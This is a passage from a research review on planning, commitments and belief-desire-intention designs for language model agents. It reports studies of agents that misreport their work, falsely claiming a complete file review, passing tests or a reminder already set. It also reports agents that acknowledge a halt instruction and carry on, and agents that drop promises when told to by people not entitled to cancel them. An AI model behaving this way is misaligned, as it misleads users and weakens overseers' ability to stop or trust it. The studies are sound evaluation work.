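The percentages are also rough, because it is often unclear whether a run follows a plan. Two people who judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs agreed on only 71 of them. Their agreement was 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On the same scale, the program that produced the percentages scored 0.31 with one person and 0.34 with the other.

Agents did better on ALFWorld when code ran the plan, but only part of the gain came from keeping to the plan. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model completed.

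| | Plan given as text | Fixed plan, run by code | Subgoals, run by code | Several plans tried, best run kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 48 | 56 | 84 | 92 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 54 | 55 | 71 | 80 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 15 | 52 | 60 | 50 |

The fixed plan comes closest to testing enforcement alone, because code steps the agent through the plan without revising it. Enforcing a fixed plan helped Gemma greatly, DeepSeek a little and Qwen hardly at all. The larger gains for DeepSeek and Qwen came from executors that divided the task among workers or made several fresh attempts. On WebArena, DeepSeek completed 37 percent of tasks with an enforced fixed plan, compared with 47 percent with the plan as text. The comparison is not exact, because agents with the plan as text had chosen which type of plan to write.

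Enforcing the order of a plan's steps does not ensure that the agent finishes them, and a BDI interpreter has the same limitation. When code ran a fixed plan, agents completed every step in only 54 to 73 percent of ALFWorld tasks before they ran out of actions.

### Commitments in a strategy game

Agents also fail to do things they have said they will do soon. In *CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026), language models played Civilization VI, a strategy game in which a match can last more than 300 turns. At the end of each turn, the agent wrote a diary entry that included concrete actions for the next five to ten turns. The researchers checked 142 of these commitments. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 completed between 48.2 and 65.8 percent of theirs within ten turns, counting a partly completed commitment as half.

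Delay explains only some of the shortfall. When Andrews and colleagues gave agents 20 turns instead of 10 to follow through, the combined score rose from 57.7 to 63.4 percent. The score doesn't distinguish forgetting from sensible replanning, such as dropping a plan to found a second city because an enemy has appeared. But agents also failed to keep a commitment to check how close each player was to winning, which takes a single tool call. Their instructions told them to check every 20 turns, but on average they did so only every 30 to 75. In 8 of 20 defeats that a check could have predicted, the agent had not checked in the last 20 turns.

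### Bad plans and good plans badly followed

If an agent fails, its developer needs to know whether the plan was wrong or the agent departed from it. In *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) introduced a framework for distinguishing the two. GPA stands for goal, plan and action. The framework measures plan quality (whether the plan suits the goal and the available tools), plan adherence (whether the actions match the plan, whatever its quality) and goal fulfilment (whether the result satisfies the user). Other measures cover the choice and use of tools, the logic of each step, and efficiency. A separate language model judge scores each measure.

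Jia and colleagues applied the framework to 59 runs of a research agent in which experts had marked 281 errors. They assigned 65 of the errors to plan adherence and 14 to plan quality, though an error could belong to more than one category. The experts had rated 52 of the adherence errors and 3 of the plan quality errors as high-impact. This agent made far more errors in following its plans than in forming them. Errors of logic and tool use were more common than either.

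The adherence judge caught 89 percent of the errors in its category. Only 52 percent of the errors it flagged were on the experts' list, although some of the others were real errors that the experts had missed. A developer could use the judge to find passages worth reading, but would have to check each one.

The framework can assess plan quality and adherence only when the agent makes its plan visible. Two of the three agents in the study, a coding agent and a commercial data-analysis agent, did not show their plans, so Jia and colleagues did not use the plan judges on them.

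### When the choice settles

All these measures compare what an agent writes with what it does later. To find out whether the writing causes the action, researchers have to look at how the agent makes a single choice. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. The model had to move through a grid drawn in text to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At each step it saw the whole grid, wrote out its reasoning and chose one of four directions.

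Okcu and colleagues cut off the reasoning at up to 80 points per decision, made the model answer immediately, and recorded the probability it gave to each direction. They counted the choice as settled once the most probable direction stopped changing. Over 1,276 decisions, the median choice settled 49 percent of the way through the reasoning. The most probable direction changed six times on average before the choice settled.

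In all but one of the 753 decisions where Okcu and colleagues could identify a written announcement, the model's preference had settled before the announcement, by a median of 523 tokens. Part of this gap comes from how they defined an announcement. It had to be a concluding sentence that named the final direction, with no later sentence naming a different one. If the model announced a move and then double-checked another, the first announcement did not count.

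In 63 percent of decisions, the model had named at least one direction as a candidate before its preference settled. The text therefore shows some of the deliberation as it happens, but the conclusion appears late.

### From belief to action

The study's title refers to a second measurement. Okcu and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to estimate from the model's internal activations where it "believed" it was and whether it had the key. They also inferred from its moves how much it valued each position. The belief-action gap is then

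```
gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the chosen move
```

with both expectations taken over the estimated beliefs. In their constructed example, moving right is worth 2.47 on average and moving up is worth 3.95, so an agent that moves right has a gap of 1.48. An agent that always chose the best move by its own beliefs would have a gap of zero.

The average gap between the model's moves and its estimated beliefs was 0.467 when it had to answer without reasoning and 0.268 after it had reasoned. More accurate beliefs don't explain the smaller gap, because the probes identified the exact position 34.8 percent of the time before reasoning and only 13.1 percent afterwards. The size of the gap is uncertain because the inferred values predicted only 29 percent of new moves before reasoning and 45 percent after it, while guessing among four directions would get 25 percent.

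Asking the model about the grid gives more direct evidence. In three cases where it walked into a wall, it correctly answered that the direction was blocked. Its preferred direction also seldom changed because a belief was corrected. That direction changed 682 times in the decisions that Okcu and colleagues examined this way, and only 14 of those changes coincided with any of six answers about the current state becoming right or wrong. The questions covered nearby walls, the key and the door, so the model may have changed its view of something else, such as the best route.

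### Editing the text and editing the activations

Okcu and colleagues tested whether the written reasoning affects the model's move or only comments on a preference that settled before the announcement. They took the grid from one decision, attached reasoning from another decision that had led to a different move, and forced an answer. The model gave the move from the transplanted reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the move that belonged to the actual grid only 0.13 to 0.17.

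Transplanting only the first tenth of the reasoning had about as strong an effect, although that part would usually not yet have mentioned a possible move. Early reasoning mostly describes the grid, so in BDI terms the transplanted text may have given the model a false belief about its position without passing on an intention.

Okcu and colleagues could also change the model's choice by adding a single sentence, which claimed that another look at the grid showed the model's second-choice move to be correct. The model switched to that move every time if it had given its eventual choice a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5 percent of cases even if the probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move only 9.6 percent of the time. But the model had to answer immediately after the added sentence. If it could have kept reasoning, it might have checked the claim against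 the grid and rejected it.

Editing the activations had much less effect. Okcu and colleagues chose a stretch of up to 12 tokens at the end of the reasoning, where a probe could detect fairly well how decided the model was. Pushing the activations there towards a particular move produced that move in 3.6 percent of cases, no more often than a random push of the same size. Replacing all the activations in the stretch with those from another decision produced that decision's move in 20.8 percent of cases. Other edits might work better, since the researchers tried only certain layers and methods and had no edit known to work on this model for comparison.

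These results are consistent because the model computes its preference from the text written so far. The early reasoning helps form the choice, and the announcement mostly records it afterwards. The announcement therefore reveals the choice late, but changing the text can still change the action because the model processes all of it again before answering. A BDI agent stores a single intention that both records the choice and causes the action, whereas in gpt-oss-20b the whole text helps cause the action, and the sentence that looks most like an intention may contribute little.

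Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found a similar difference between early and late text when the same model solved competition mathematics problems. They altered a fifth of the numbers in its reasoning. The model kept its answer in 61 percent of runs when the altered numbers came before the answer had settled, and in 95 percent when they came after. Much of the later text was rechecking and expressions of doubt, which seldom affected the answer.

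The halfway point may be specific to gpt-oss-20b, which, in tests by Scalena and colleagues, settled on an answer after 43 to 68 percent of its reasoning, depending on the benchmark. In the same tests, gemma-4-26B often did so after only 13 to 23 percent. Task difficulty also matters. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) could read the final answer from the activations of two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, well before the text revealed it, especially on easy questions that mainly required recall.

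The experiments on editing moves are even narrower. They used one small model and one fixed 9-by-9 grid, in which every move had a predictable result. The model had no memory of its earlier moves, so it never had an earlier plan to keep or abandon. In a long task, the plan stays in the context while the agent acts on it, and new observations are added after it. The plan's influence could fade over those steps, and an experiment on single moves would not detect that.

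## Promises and cancelled requests

Most of an agent's tasks come from someone else, who may rely on the result or withdraw the request. Classical researchers described what an agent owes to the people and agents it works with, and experiments from 2026 test parts of their accounts on language model agents.

### Telling partners about a dropped goal

When a user delegates a task, the reason *q* in Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal can be that the user still wants the task done. If the agent learns that the user has withdrawn the request, the goal lapses, along with any subgoals that served only that goal.

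This definition doesn't require the agent to tell anyone that it has stopped. In *On Acting Together*, Levesque, Cohen and Nunes added such a requirement for partners who share a goal *p*. Each partner must keep at least a weak goal until they all know that *p* is achieved, impossible or no longer needed:

```
weak goal for p =
       believes p is false, and wants p to become true
   or  believes p is true, impossible or no longer needed,
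       and wants every partner to know this
```

An agent that privately gives up can stop working towards *p*, but it must still try to inform its partners, who might otherwise keep working or wait for it.

Milind Tambe built this rule into STEAM, a 1997 program for coordinating teams of agents. He had seen simulated helicopter pilots fail without such a rule. In one run, a pilot recognised that the mission was over and flew home, leaving the others at the battle position. Because messages take time and can reveal a team's position, a STEAM agent sends one only if

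```
chance that partners don't know × harm if they don't > cost of the message
```

### Social commitments

Munindar Singh, who had objected to Cohen and Levesque's definition, treated a promise as a relation between two parties. In his account, a debtor owes a creditor an action once some condition holds. The main acts that create or end a commitment belong to different parties:

| Act | Who performs it | Effect |
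|---|---|---|
| Create | Debtor | The debtor now owes the action |
| Discharge | Debtor | The debtor has done what it promised |
| Cancel | Debtor | The debtor backs out, perhaps with a penalty |
| Release | Creditor, or an authority whose rules apply | The debtor no longer owes the action |

An intention belongs to the agent alone, so the agent can drop it without anyone noticing. But a social commitment remains in force even if the agent that owes it has forgotten it or privately given up on it.

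### Cancelling half a delivery

Suppose a mailroom clerk asks a delivery robot to take a parcel to room 214 and a toner cartridge to room 305. The robot agrees and arranges for a second robot to meet it on the second floor and carry the toner to the third. While the first robot is on the ramp, the clerk cancels the toner delivery.

| Goal | Reason for it | After the cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| Parcel in room 214 | The clerk wants it there | Keep |
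| Toner in room 305 | The clerk wants it there | Drop |
| Meet the second robot | Toner delivery | Drop, and tell the second robot |
| Reach the second floor | Parcel delivery or toner delivery | Keep |

The last row shows why the program has to record every reason for a goal. If the program had stored only the toner as the reason for going to the second floor, the robot would turn round with the parcel still on its tray. The toner is on the tray too, and the robot needs a new goal to return it to the mailroom. If a passing colleague then says not to bother with the parcel, the robot still owes the clerk the delivery.

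A language model agent would have to work this out from the conversation, unless its harness tracked the dependencies. *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026) describes a system in which a manager can cancel a running subtask. By default, any subtask that was waiting for the cancelled one goes ahead as if it had finished. Under that default, the second robot in the example would set off for room 305 without any toner. To prevent this, the manager has to change the dependent subtasks itself. If it removes the cancelled subtask from the plan, the system's code rejects the new plan if any other subtask still depends on the removed one.

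### Three predictions

These accounts imply that an agent should promise only what it can deliver, report when it gives up part of a task, and accept a release only from someone entitled to grant it. A program that stores each commitment with its creditor, reason and status can check these rules in code. Most language model agents have only the conversation to rely on, so the prediction is that they will often break each rule, but less often if they keep a record of their commitments. The prediction is wrong if agents follow the rules reliably without a record, or if keeping one makes no difference.

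### Promises the agent cannot keep

A chatbot that runs only when the user writes to it cannot send a reminder tomorrow that the rent is due. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models promise such things anyway, using 293 requests for reminders, alerts, callbacks and other later actions. The model had either no tools, a few basic ones such as a clock, or the basic tools plus a scheduler, a memory or a way to contact human staff. A reply failed if it promised something impossible, claimed an action that no tool had performed, or made a feasible promise without calling the tool needed to keep it.

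Four open-weight models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, given no tools and no information about when they would run, failed in 45.9 percent of replies, mostly by promising things they could not do. In 8.7 percent of all replies, they claimed that the action was already done, as in "Done! I've set a reminder". OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4 percent of replies and usually told the user that it could not do what they asked.

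The failure rate measured for the open-weight models is probably higher than it would be in ordinary use. The automatic checker flagged some replies that human annotators considered acceptable, and correcting for this could lower the rate to 31.5 percent. Models also failed more often on requests that the researchers wrote from templates (51.7 percent) than on real voice-assistant commands (26.2 percent). GPT-6.1 Sol's result has a different weakness, because the model judged its own replies.

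Tang and colleagues tried three remedies on the open-weight models. The table shows the change in percentage points. A needless refusal means that the model declined a request it could have fulfilled with the available tools.

| Remedy | Failures, no tools | Failures, with scheduler | Needless refusals, with scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| State when the model runs and what it remembers | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
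| Also tell it to call the right tool or decline | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check each reply and rewrite failures | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

When the model had no tools, stating what the system could do nearly halved the failures. Many of the empty promises therefore came from missing information about the system's abilities. When the model had a scheduler, the same information made no difference. Rewriting a reply removed the false promise but did not set the reminder.

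A scheduler call is the closest counterpart here to storing an intention, because the reminder then doesn't depend on the model remembering it. Even with a scheduler available, the open-weight models failed to call it for 7.6 percent of the promises that required it, not counting replies that first asked for missing details. The first part of the prediction therefore holds for small models but mostly fails for GPT-6.1 Sol, which rarely made empty promises even without a record of its commitments.

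### Giving up without saying so

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' plans, tool calls and final reports from real developers' sessions. In the 2,646 sessions with a usable plan, agents abandoned an average of 27.7 percent of the planned steps. This figure is rough because the study matched steps only by broad type, such as reading or writing a file. Developers were no more likely to correct the code later when the agent had departed further from its plan, so dropping steps was not necessarily a mistake.

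The study also found that the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the work. It measured this with

```
repair = overlap(report, plan) − overlap(report, log)
```

where each overlap is the share of the report's sequence of action types that also occurs, in the same order, in the plan or the log of tool calls. Part of the trend is built into this measure. If the log contains the whole plan in order, anything the report shares with the plan is also in the log, so the score cannot be positive. The score can become positive only when the agent has departed from the plan. Some reports were plainly wrong, such as one that said all tests had passed when the agent had only searched through the test files. But the study did not measure how often agents disclosed the steps they had dropped.

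Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested disclosure directly in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They asked agents built on twelve models to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service, and to report how they had scoped the review. All the files fitted in each model's context window. A file counted as read if the agent had seen even one line that appeared only in that file.

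Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs. In 52.8 percent of those incomplete runs they claimed to have read everything, and in another 27.5 percent they did not mention the unread files. Claude Opus 5 was the most open, but its reports still misled the reader in 59 percent of its incomplete runs, compared with 96.2 percent for GPT-5.6-luna.

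The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 percent of them, compared with 32.4 percent for agents that had read at least part of every file. Requiring agents to share the work with subagents made complete reviews more common, but 83 to 100 percent of the remaining incomplete reviews, depending on the model, were still misleading.

This is strong evidence that agents fail to report incomplete work, though the rates may not apply to other tasks. Smyth and colleagues used only five scenarios, which they designed to be demanding after simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. An agent may also never have intended to read every file, in which case it still misled the user but did not abandon a goal.

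Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward reports that look complete. OpenAI had given the same explanation for false claims by its earlier model o3, and responded by rewarding models for admitting failure on impossible tasks. Yet the later GPT-5.6 models were misleading in 93.6 percent of their incomplete runs. A more direct remedy would be for the harness to use the tool calls to list the unread files, as the researchers did, and attach that list to the report.

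### Who can cancel a promise

In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) placed an assistant in a simulated workplace chat. In a typical episode, Alice asks it to book a room once the agenda is final, and it promises to. Somebody later cancels the request: Alice, a colleague she has named to decide, another colleague, her manager or a bot. After some unrelated messages, the agenda becomes final and the assistant either books the room or doesn't.

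By default, only Alice or the person she named can release the assistant from its promise. The table gives results for six models that received no policy on who may cancel. It leaves out direct cancellations and hints from the manager, whose authority is unclear without a policy.

| Model | Dropped the promise when nobody had cancelled | Dropped it on the word of someone not entitled to cancel | Kept it after a valid release |
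|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8% | 18% | 67% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 8% | 19% | 53% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 61% | 32% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 36% | 58% | 21% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 31% | 64% | 4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 28% | 0% |

Llama's high figure in the middle column comes from forgetting, since it dropped the promise just as often when nobody had cancelled. Qwen3.5-9B typically acknowledged Alice's cancellation, then booked the room anyway a few turns later. The strongest models almost always respected a valid release, but they also obeyed other people. When an ordinary colleague told the assistant directly not to act, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 89 percent of runs and GPT-6.1 Sol in 83 percent. The figures in the middle column are lower because they also include hints and messages from the bot, which GPT-6.1 Sol usually checked with Alice.

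A short policy stating who could cancel a promise almost entirely stopped GPT-6.1 Sol from dropping promises without authorisation. The policy did little to stop Qwen3.5-9B from acting on promises that Alice had cancelled, and GPT-6 Luna acted on cancelled promises more often with the policy than without it.

Wei and colleagues then gave the models a record of each open promise and its creditor. Models accepted fewer unauthorised cancellations, but Gemma carried out 74 percent of released promises, up from 53 percent. The record still listed the promise as open after Alice had cancelled it. When the researchers added to the record whether the promise had been released, the rate fell to 32 percent.

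An agent could also keep the record itself, using tools to add promises to a ledger and update their status. With the ledger, Qwen3.5-9B carried out only 6 percent of released promises, and GPT-6 Luna none. But without the policy, the models also recorded cancellations by people who had no right to cancel, in 42 to 85 percent of the relevant runs. Adding the ledger to the policy raised GPT-6 Luna's overall accuracy from 49 to 83 percent. The other four models tested with the ledger improved by smaller amounts that could be due to chance.

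These results support the prediction that a record helps, provided the agent also knows who may change it. A BDI program could use code to compare the speaker with the creditor before changing a promise's status, but Wei and colleagues left that comparison to the model. GPT-6.1 Sol reached 81 percent accuracy with the policy and no ledger, so a strong model may need only the policy, at least in conversations this short.

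### Interrupting an agent at work

Experiments on changed requests mostly test whether an agent can work out what the user now wants. In *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user adds, replaces and withdraws requirements before asking for the result. All eight models did worse than when they received the final request in one message. Claude Opus 4.7 fully solved 59.2 percent of the tasks given in one message, but only 18.4 percent after a conversation with many changes. In a control, equally long conversations without changes lowered scores only slightly.

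The models often left the withdrawn item out of their answers, so they were not simply ignoring withdrawals. In function-calling tasks, a common error was putting a replacement value in the wrong place. Having a separate model maintain a list of current requirements raised the average score from 0.367 to 0.467, but the experiment could not show that this list worked better than an ordinary recap made with the same number of model calls.

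Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, interrupted agents partway through tasks on simulated websites. In one condition, the user withdrew an unnecessary constraint, such as an extra search filter. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 85 of 165 tasks when it received this message and 50 when it did not. The agent could therefore use a withdrawal, but it never had to abandon a subtask or undo finished work.

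Munirathinam (2026) ran a simpler test in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, telling agents that were checking a server to stop altogether. None of the 40 runs with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stopped. When the halt notice appeared in the conversation, the agents always acknowledged it and then finished the task. When it appeared in the server's output, they never mentioned it. Ignoring a notice in the server's output could be sensible, because an attacker might have planted it, but that does not excuse the agents that acknowledged the notice in the conversation and continued. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80 percent of runs. The models are old and the samples are small. In a separate test across six models, the harness ended the loop when its code detected the notice, and all 120 runs stopped.

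Even stopping the loop may not stop an action that has already begun. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) found that a tool in widely used agent frameworks could still take effect after the run appeared cancelled to the user. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) notes that MCP Tasks and A2A, two protocols for handing work to other systems, support cancellation but do not guarantee that work already done will be reversed.

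There seem to be no good tests of the toner example. *AgentChangeBench* (2025) and *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) study changing requests, but they focus on users who move to a new goal or revise a detail. A better test would cancel one half of a task after the agent had started both halves and passed some of the work to a subagent. It would check whether the agent kept the steps that the other half still needed, told the subagent to stop, and either reversed the unwanted work or reported what it could not reverse.

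## Language models inside BDI programs

Several research groups have put language models inside BDI programs. The interpreter still stores goals and runs plans, and the language model has a limited job, such as understanding a user's sentence or writing a missing plan. If language model agents fail partly because nothing enforces their intentions, the same model should complete more tasks inside a BDI program than in an ordinary loop of reasoning and tool calls.

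### Which parts of the loop use learning

Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, sorted 98 papers by the part of the BDI loop where each used machine learning. About half used large language models. The table shows five parts of the loop, and a paper can count under more than one.

| Part of the loop | Papers |
|---|---|
| Planning | 62 |
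| Representing beliefs | 46 |
| Revising beliefs | 7 |
| Filtering intentions | 3 |
| Generating options | 0 |

Of the 62 papers on planning, 51 used the learned component to write plans, which programmers wrote by hand in classical BDI systems. Hardly any used learning for the filter, which in Bratman's theory protects existing intentions from new proposals. Agiollo and Omicini suggest that researchers avoid such steps because the results need checking and learned models are hard to check.

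The counts also reflect the survey's selection of papers, which included agents with no BDI interpreter as long as their parts resembled beliefs or plans. An ordinary language model agent may generate options and discard some within a single piece of reasoning, leaving no separate component to count. The four systems below are closer to the classical design, though the last one leaves most of the interpreter's choices to the model.

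### Plans in English

Ichida, Meneguzzi and Cardoso (2024), in *BDI Agents in Natural Language Environments*, built NatBDI, an agent whose plans are in a restricted form of English. In its format, the delivery robot's lift plan might look like this:

```
IF your task is to reach the second floor
CONSIDERING you are in the lobby
    AND the lift is working
THEN:
    walk to the lift,
    ride to the second floor
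```

NatBDI receives a written description of its surroundings and stores each sentence as a belief. A small language model then judges entailment, meaning whether one sentence follows from another. For a set of beliefs *B* and a plan's conditions *C*, the plan applies if

```
for every c in C, there is a b in B such that entails(b, c)
```

The model decides only whether each condition holds. The interpreter selects an applicable plan, runs its steps and keeps track of subgoals, as in AgentSpeak. If it finds no plan, or the plan fails, it takes actions from a fallback policy trained by reinforcement learning.

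The formula compares one belief with one condition at a time, so it misses any condition that follows only from several beliefs together. For example, it could miss "the lift can take you to room 214" when the beliefs are "the lift goes to the second floor" and "room 214 is on the second floor". NatBDI also replaces its old beliefs with each new observation. This works in its test environment, which describes the current state in full each time, but a robot that had to remember another room would need a different method.

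Ichida and colleagues tested NatBDI on two tasks in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of elementary-school science. One task was to find a non-living object and put it in a container, and the other was to melt a substance. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Plans for finding an object | Score | Plans for melting | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 4 | 0.14 |
| 15 | 0.84 | 7 | 0.36 |
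| 23 | 0.91 | 10 | 0.57 |
| 30 | 0.98 | 13 | 0.67 |

The improvement mostly measures how useful the plans were. Ichida and colleagues derived them from step-by-step solutions published with ScienceWorld and added routes that a search program had found between rooms. The agent with no plans had only the fallback policy, which had to learn the tasks by trial and error.

The agent also did much better with a more accurate entailment model. On a standard test of entailment, the largest of three models was right 90.8 percent of the time and the smallest 82.2 percent. With all 13 melting plans available, the agent scored 0.67 with the largest model and 0.23 with the smallest. One wrong judgement early in a task can leave the agent without a plan, so it never reaches the later subgoals. The melting scores are rough because they cover only nine variations of the task.

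### Speech for existing agents

*Let Me Talk to You!* (Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando, 2025) presents ChatBDI, which lets people talk to agents written in Jason. It works with existing programs because Jason agents can receive new plans by message. ChatBDI adds an agent that sends each existing agent a few plans for listing the expressions in its beliefs and plans. When a user types a sentence, an embedding model, which represents texts as numbers so that their meanings can be compared, finds the closest expression on the list. A language model then fills in the details and classifies the sentence as a statement, a question or a request. The receiving agent treats the result like a message from any other agent, so its own program determines the response.

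Gatti and colleagues demonstrated this on two existing programs with only minor technical adjustments. In one, a simulated auction, a person typed two bids and won with the second. In the other, a household robot that fetches beer explained its plans in English.

They then measured each step of the translation on 229 sentences from ten domains, averaging over many small models that ran on a laptop.

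| Step | Correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Find the closest expression | 82.9% | 0.06 seconds |
| Choose the type of message | 63.6% | 1.4 seconds |
| Write the exact content | 25.2% | 9.3 seconds |

Both the type and the content were right in only 17.5 percent of cases. Even this figure excludes mistakes in the first step, because the researchers gave the model expressions of the correct kind when testing the third. Stronger models did much better on individual steps. The best one chose the correct message type more than 90 percent of the time, and another wrote the exact content 45 percent of the time.

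Some of the errors were only a wrong capital letter or quotation mark, which Gatti and colleagues think ordinary code could correct. If left uncorrected, a wrong capital can change the meaning, because AgentSpeak treats a word that begins with a capital as a variable. An agent told about a flight to `Paris` instead of `paris` may take it to mean a flight to anywhere.

A mistake about the type of message can be worse. Suppose a user asks the delivery robot, "Tell me whether the lift is working." If the model classifies this as a statement, the robot adds the belief that the lift is working and may act on it. ChatBDI teaches agents to report messages they cannot process, but this message would be valid, so the robot would not report it. A language model agent could misread the sentence too, but it might notice the mistake later because the original words would remain in its context, while the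 BDI agent would have only the false belief.

A fixed vocabulary might make translation more reliable. In *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency*, Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues (2025) defined one for beliefs, desires, intentions and the relations between them, and included it in prompts to GPT-4o. In two of nine tests, the model found inconsistencies that it had missed without the vocabulary. One of these is doubtful, because the model objected to someone buying water filters while at work, which a person could easily do online.

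Zuppiroli and colleagues call the experiment a proof of feasibility and say that it does not fully separate the effect of the vocabulary from that of the prompt's design. The vocabulary has no rule for detecting a conflict between two intentions, so another program or the language model has to check for one. The vocabulary was more useful to them in a separate demonstration, where the data already had a clear structure. A rule-based system turned database records about Italian scholars into beliefs and wrote its conclusions back to the database, without having to translate any English.

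### Plans written on demand

When an AgentSpeak agent has no plan for a goal, it normally fails. In *Exploiting GenAI for Plan Generation in BDI Agents*, Ciatto, Aguzzi and colleagues at the University of Bologna had a language model write the missing plans. Their example is an agent on a grid that can see only the neighbouring squares and has the goal `reach(home)` but no plans.

When the interpreter finds no suitable plan in its library, it sends a request to the language model. The prompt explains how AgentSpeak works and describes the goal, the agent's current beliefs, the other beliefs and goals it could have, and the actions it can perform. The programmer must supply short English descriptions of the goals, beliefs and actions, since a name like `free(north)` may not be clear on its own.

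In the worked example, the model returns three plans:

| Situation | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| The object is on the agent's square | Nothing, because it has reached the goal |
| The object is on a neighbouring square | Move to that square |
| The object is out of sight | Choose a random free direction, move, and pursue the goal again |

A parser adds these plans to the library, and the interpreter selects the third because home is out of sight. Its first step is a new subgoal, `random_free_dir`, which the model invented. The agent has no plan for this subgoal, so the interpreter calls the model again and receives a plan that picks a direction the agent believes to be free. The agent moves one square, looks around and selects a plan again. When it sees home, it uses the second plan to get there. The plans are written for any object, so the agent could later use them to find a box without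 calling the model.

A call to a language model can take many seconds. Ciatto and colleagues recommend suspending only the intention that needs a plan, so that the agent can continue with its other work. If it has other work to do, this would avoid some of the delay that hurt cautious agents in Tileworld.

They tested four models on this task, with five runs each. The last column shows how many beliefs the model made up that were not in the agent's program.

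| Model | Runs in which the agent reached home | New beliefs per run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 | 3 | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 0.8 |

The two models that invented the most beliefs did worst. This could be chance in so few runs, but a plausible reason is that the interpreter never selects a plan that depends on a belief no sensor or other plan adds. DeepSeek also produced an average of 0.4 useless plans per run, which either could not run or duplicated more general ones. Gemini wrote the most plans with variables, which should make them more reusable, but they were of little use in practice.

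The system's rules forbid the model from inventing actions, and code can easily check this. Checking whether a plan does what its name describes is much harder. Even in the worked example, nothing in the plan for `random_free_dir` makes the choice random. If the interpreter always took the first free direction in the order the example lists them, an agent on an empty grid would walk north to the edge and west to the corner, then step back and forth between two squares, unless it came across home on the way.

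A program would need a description of what each action does to detect such a problem in advance, and AgentSpeak programs do not normally include one. Earlier work on automatic planning for BDI agents required a detailed model of the actions, which Ciatto and colleagues say takes a lot of work to build and is often unavailable. The language model can produce a plan without one, but then a checking program has nothing to test the plan against. Ciatto and colleagues leave checks during execution to future work.

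### A loop that relies on the model throughout

The agent in *A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning* (Lawton, Sacharny and Henderson, 2026) uses the language model for much more. The University of Utah researchers use "self-aware" to mean that the prompts describe how later parts of the program will use the model's output.

The language model extracts beliefs and a desire from the user's question, forms an intention, and reads the whole plan library to choose a plan. If no plan fits, it writes one. It carries out each step with its tools and later revises plans that failed. Ordinary code puts the steps in order, stores the beliefs, checks the results and decides when to stop.

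One test question asks how many thousand hours the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would need to cover the distance to the moon at his record pace. A suitable plan looks up his pace and the distance, divides one by the other and rounds the result. Each step must produce a belief with a particular name, such as `numerator`, and the code checks that this belief exists. About 90 percent of the conditions are checks of this kind. For the others, the agent tries a logic program and then, if necessary, a language model.

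This check does not test whether the value is correct, because a belief called `denominator` exists whichever speed it contains. In one run, the agent looked up the speed of light instead of Kipchoge's pace and answered with a tiny fraction of an hour. When the agent started with a plan saved from earlier runs, it looked up the right quantities and calculated 16.95, but the benchmark marked this wrong too because the expected answer was 17.

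The names given to beliefs also cause problems. In the sample output for this question, the model calls both the distance to the moon and Kipchoge's speed `target_entity`. The agent overwrites a belief when a step adds another with the same name, so this clash could lose a fact. In some runs, a step saved its result under an unexpected name, and the later steps that needed it never started.

Lawton and colleagues ran the agent on 53 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires searching the web, reading files and doing arithmetic. With the small model Qwen3-8B, it answered five correctly in a single attempt. It also answered five correctly even when it began with 52 plans saved from earlier attempts at the same questions. In those earlier attempts, it had up to three tries at each question, with feedback on wrong answers, and got seven right.

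Many of the failures had little to do with intentions. Web searches returned the wrong information, and the agent often searched the web when the answer was in a file it had. Lawton and colleagues therefore argue that the scores do not measure the value of a BDI design. That is reasonable, but it also means the scores do not support the design.

### What the experiments compare

| System | Test | Comparison |
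|---|---|---|
| NatBDI | Two ScienceWorld tasks | Fallback policy without plans |
| ChatBDI | Translating 229 sentences | Different models for the same translation |
| Bologna plan generator | Reaching home on a grid | Plans written by experts |
| Utah agent | 53 GAIA questions | The same agent with and without saved plans |

None of these experiments also ran the same language model on the same tasks as an ordinary agent, without the BDI program. Lawton and colleagues mention that early GPT-4 systems answered about 30 percent of the easiest GAIA questions, but GPT-4 is a much larger model than Qwen3-8B. The experiments therefore show that a BDI program can use a language model, but not whether the model performs any better as a result.

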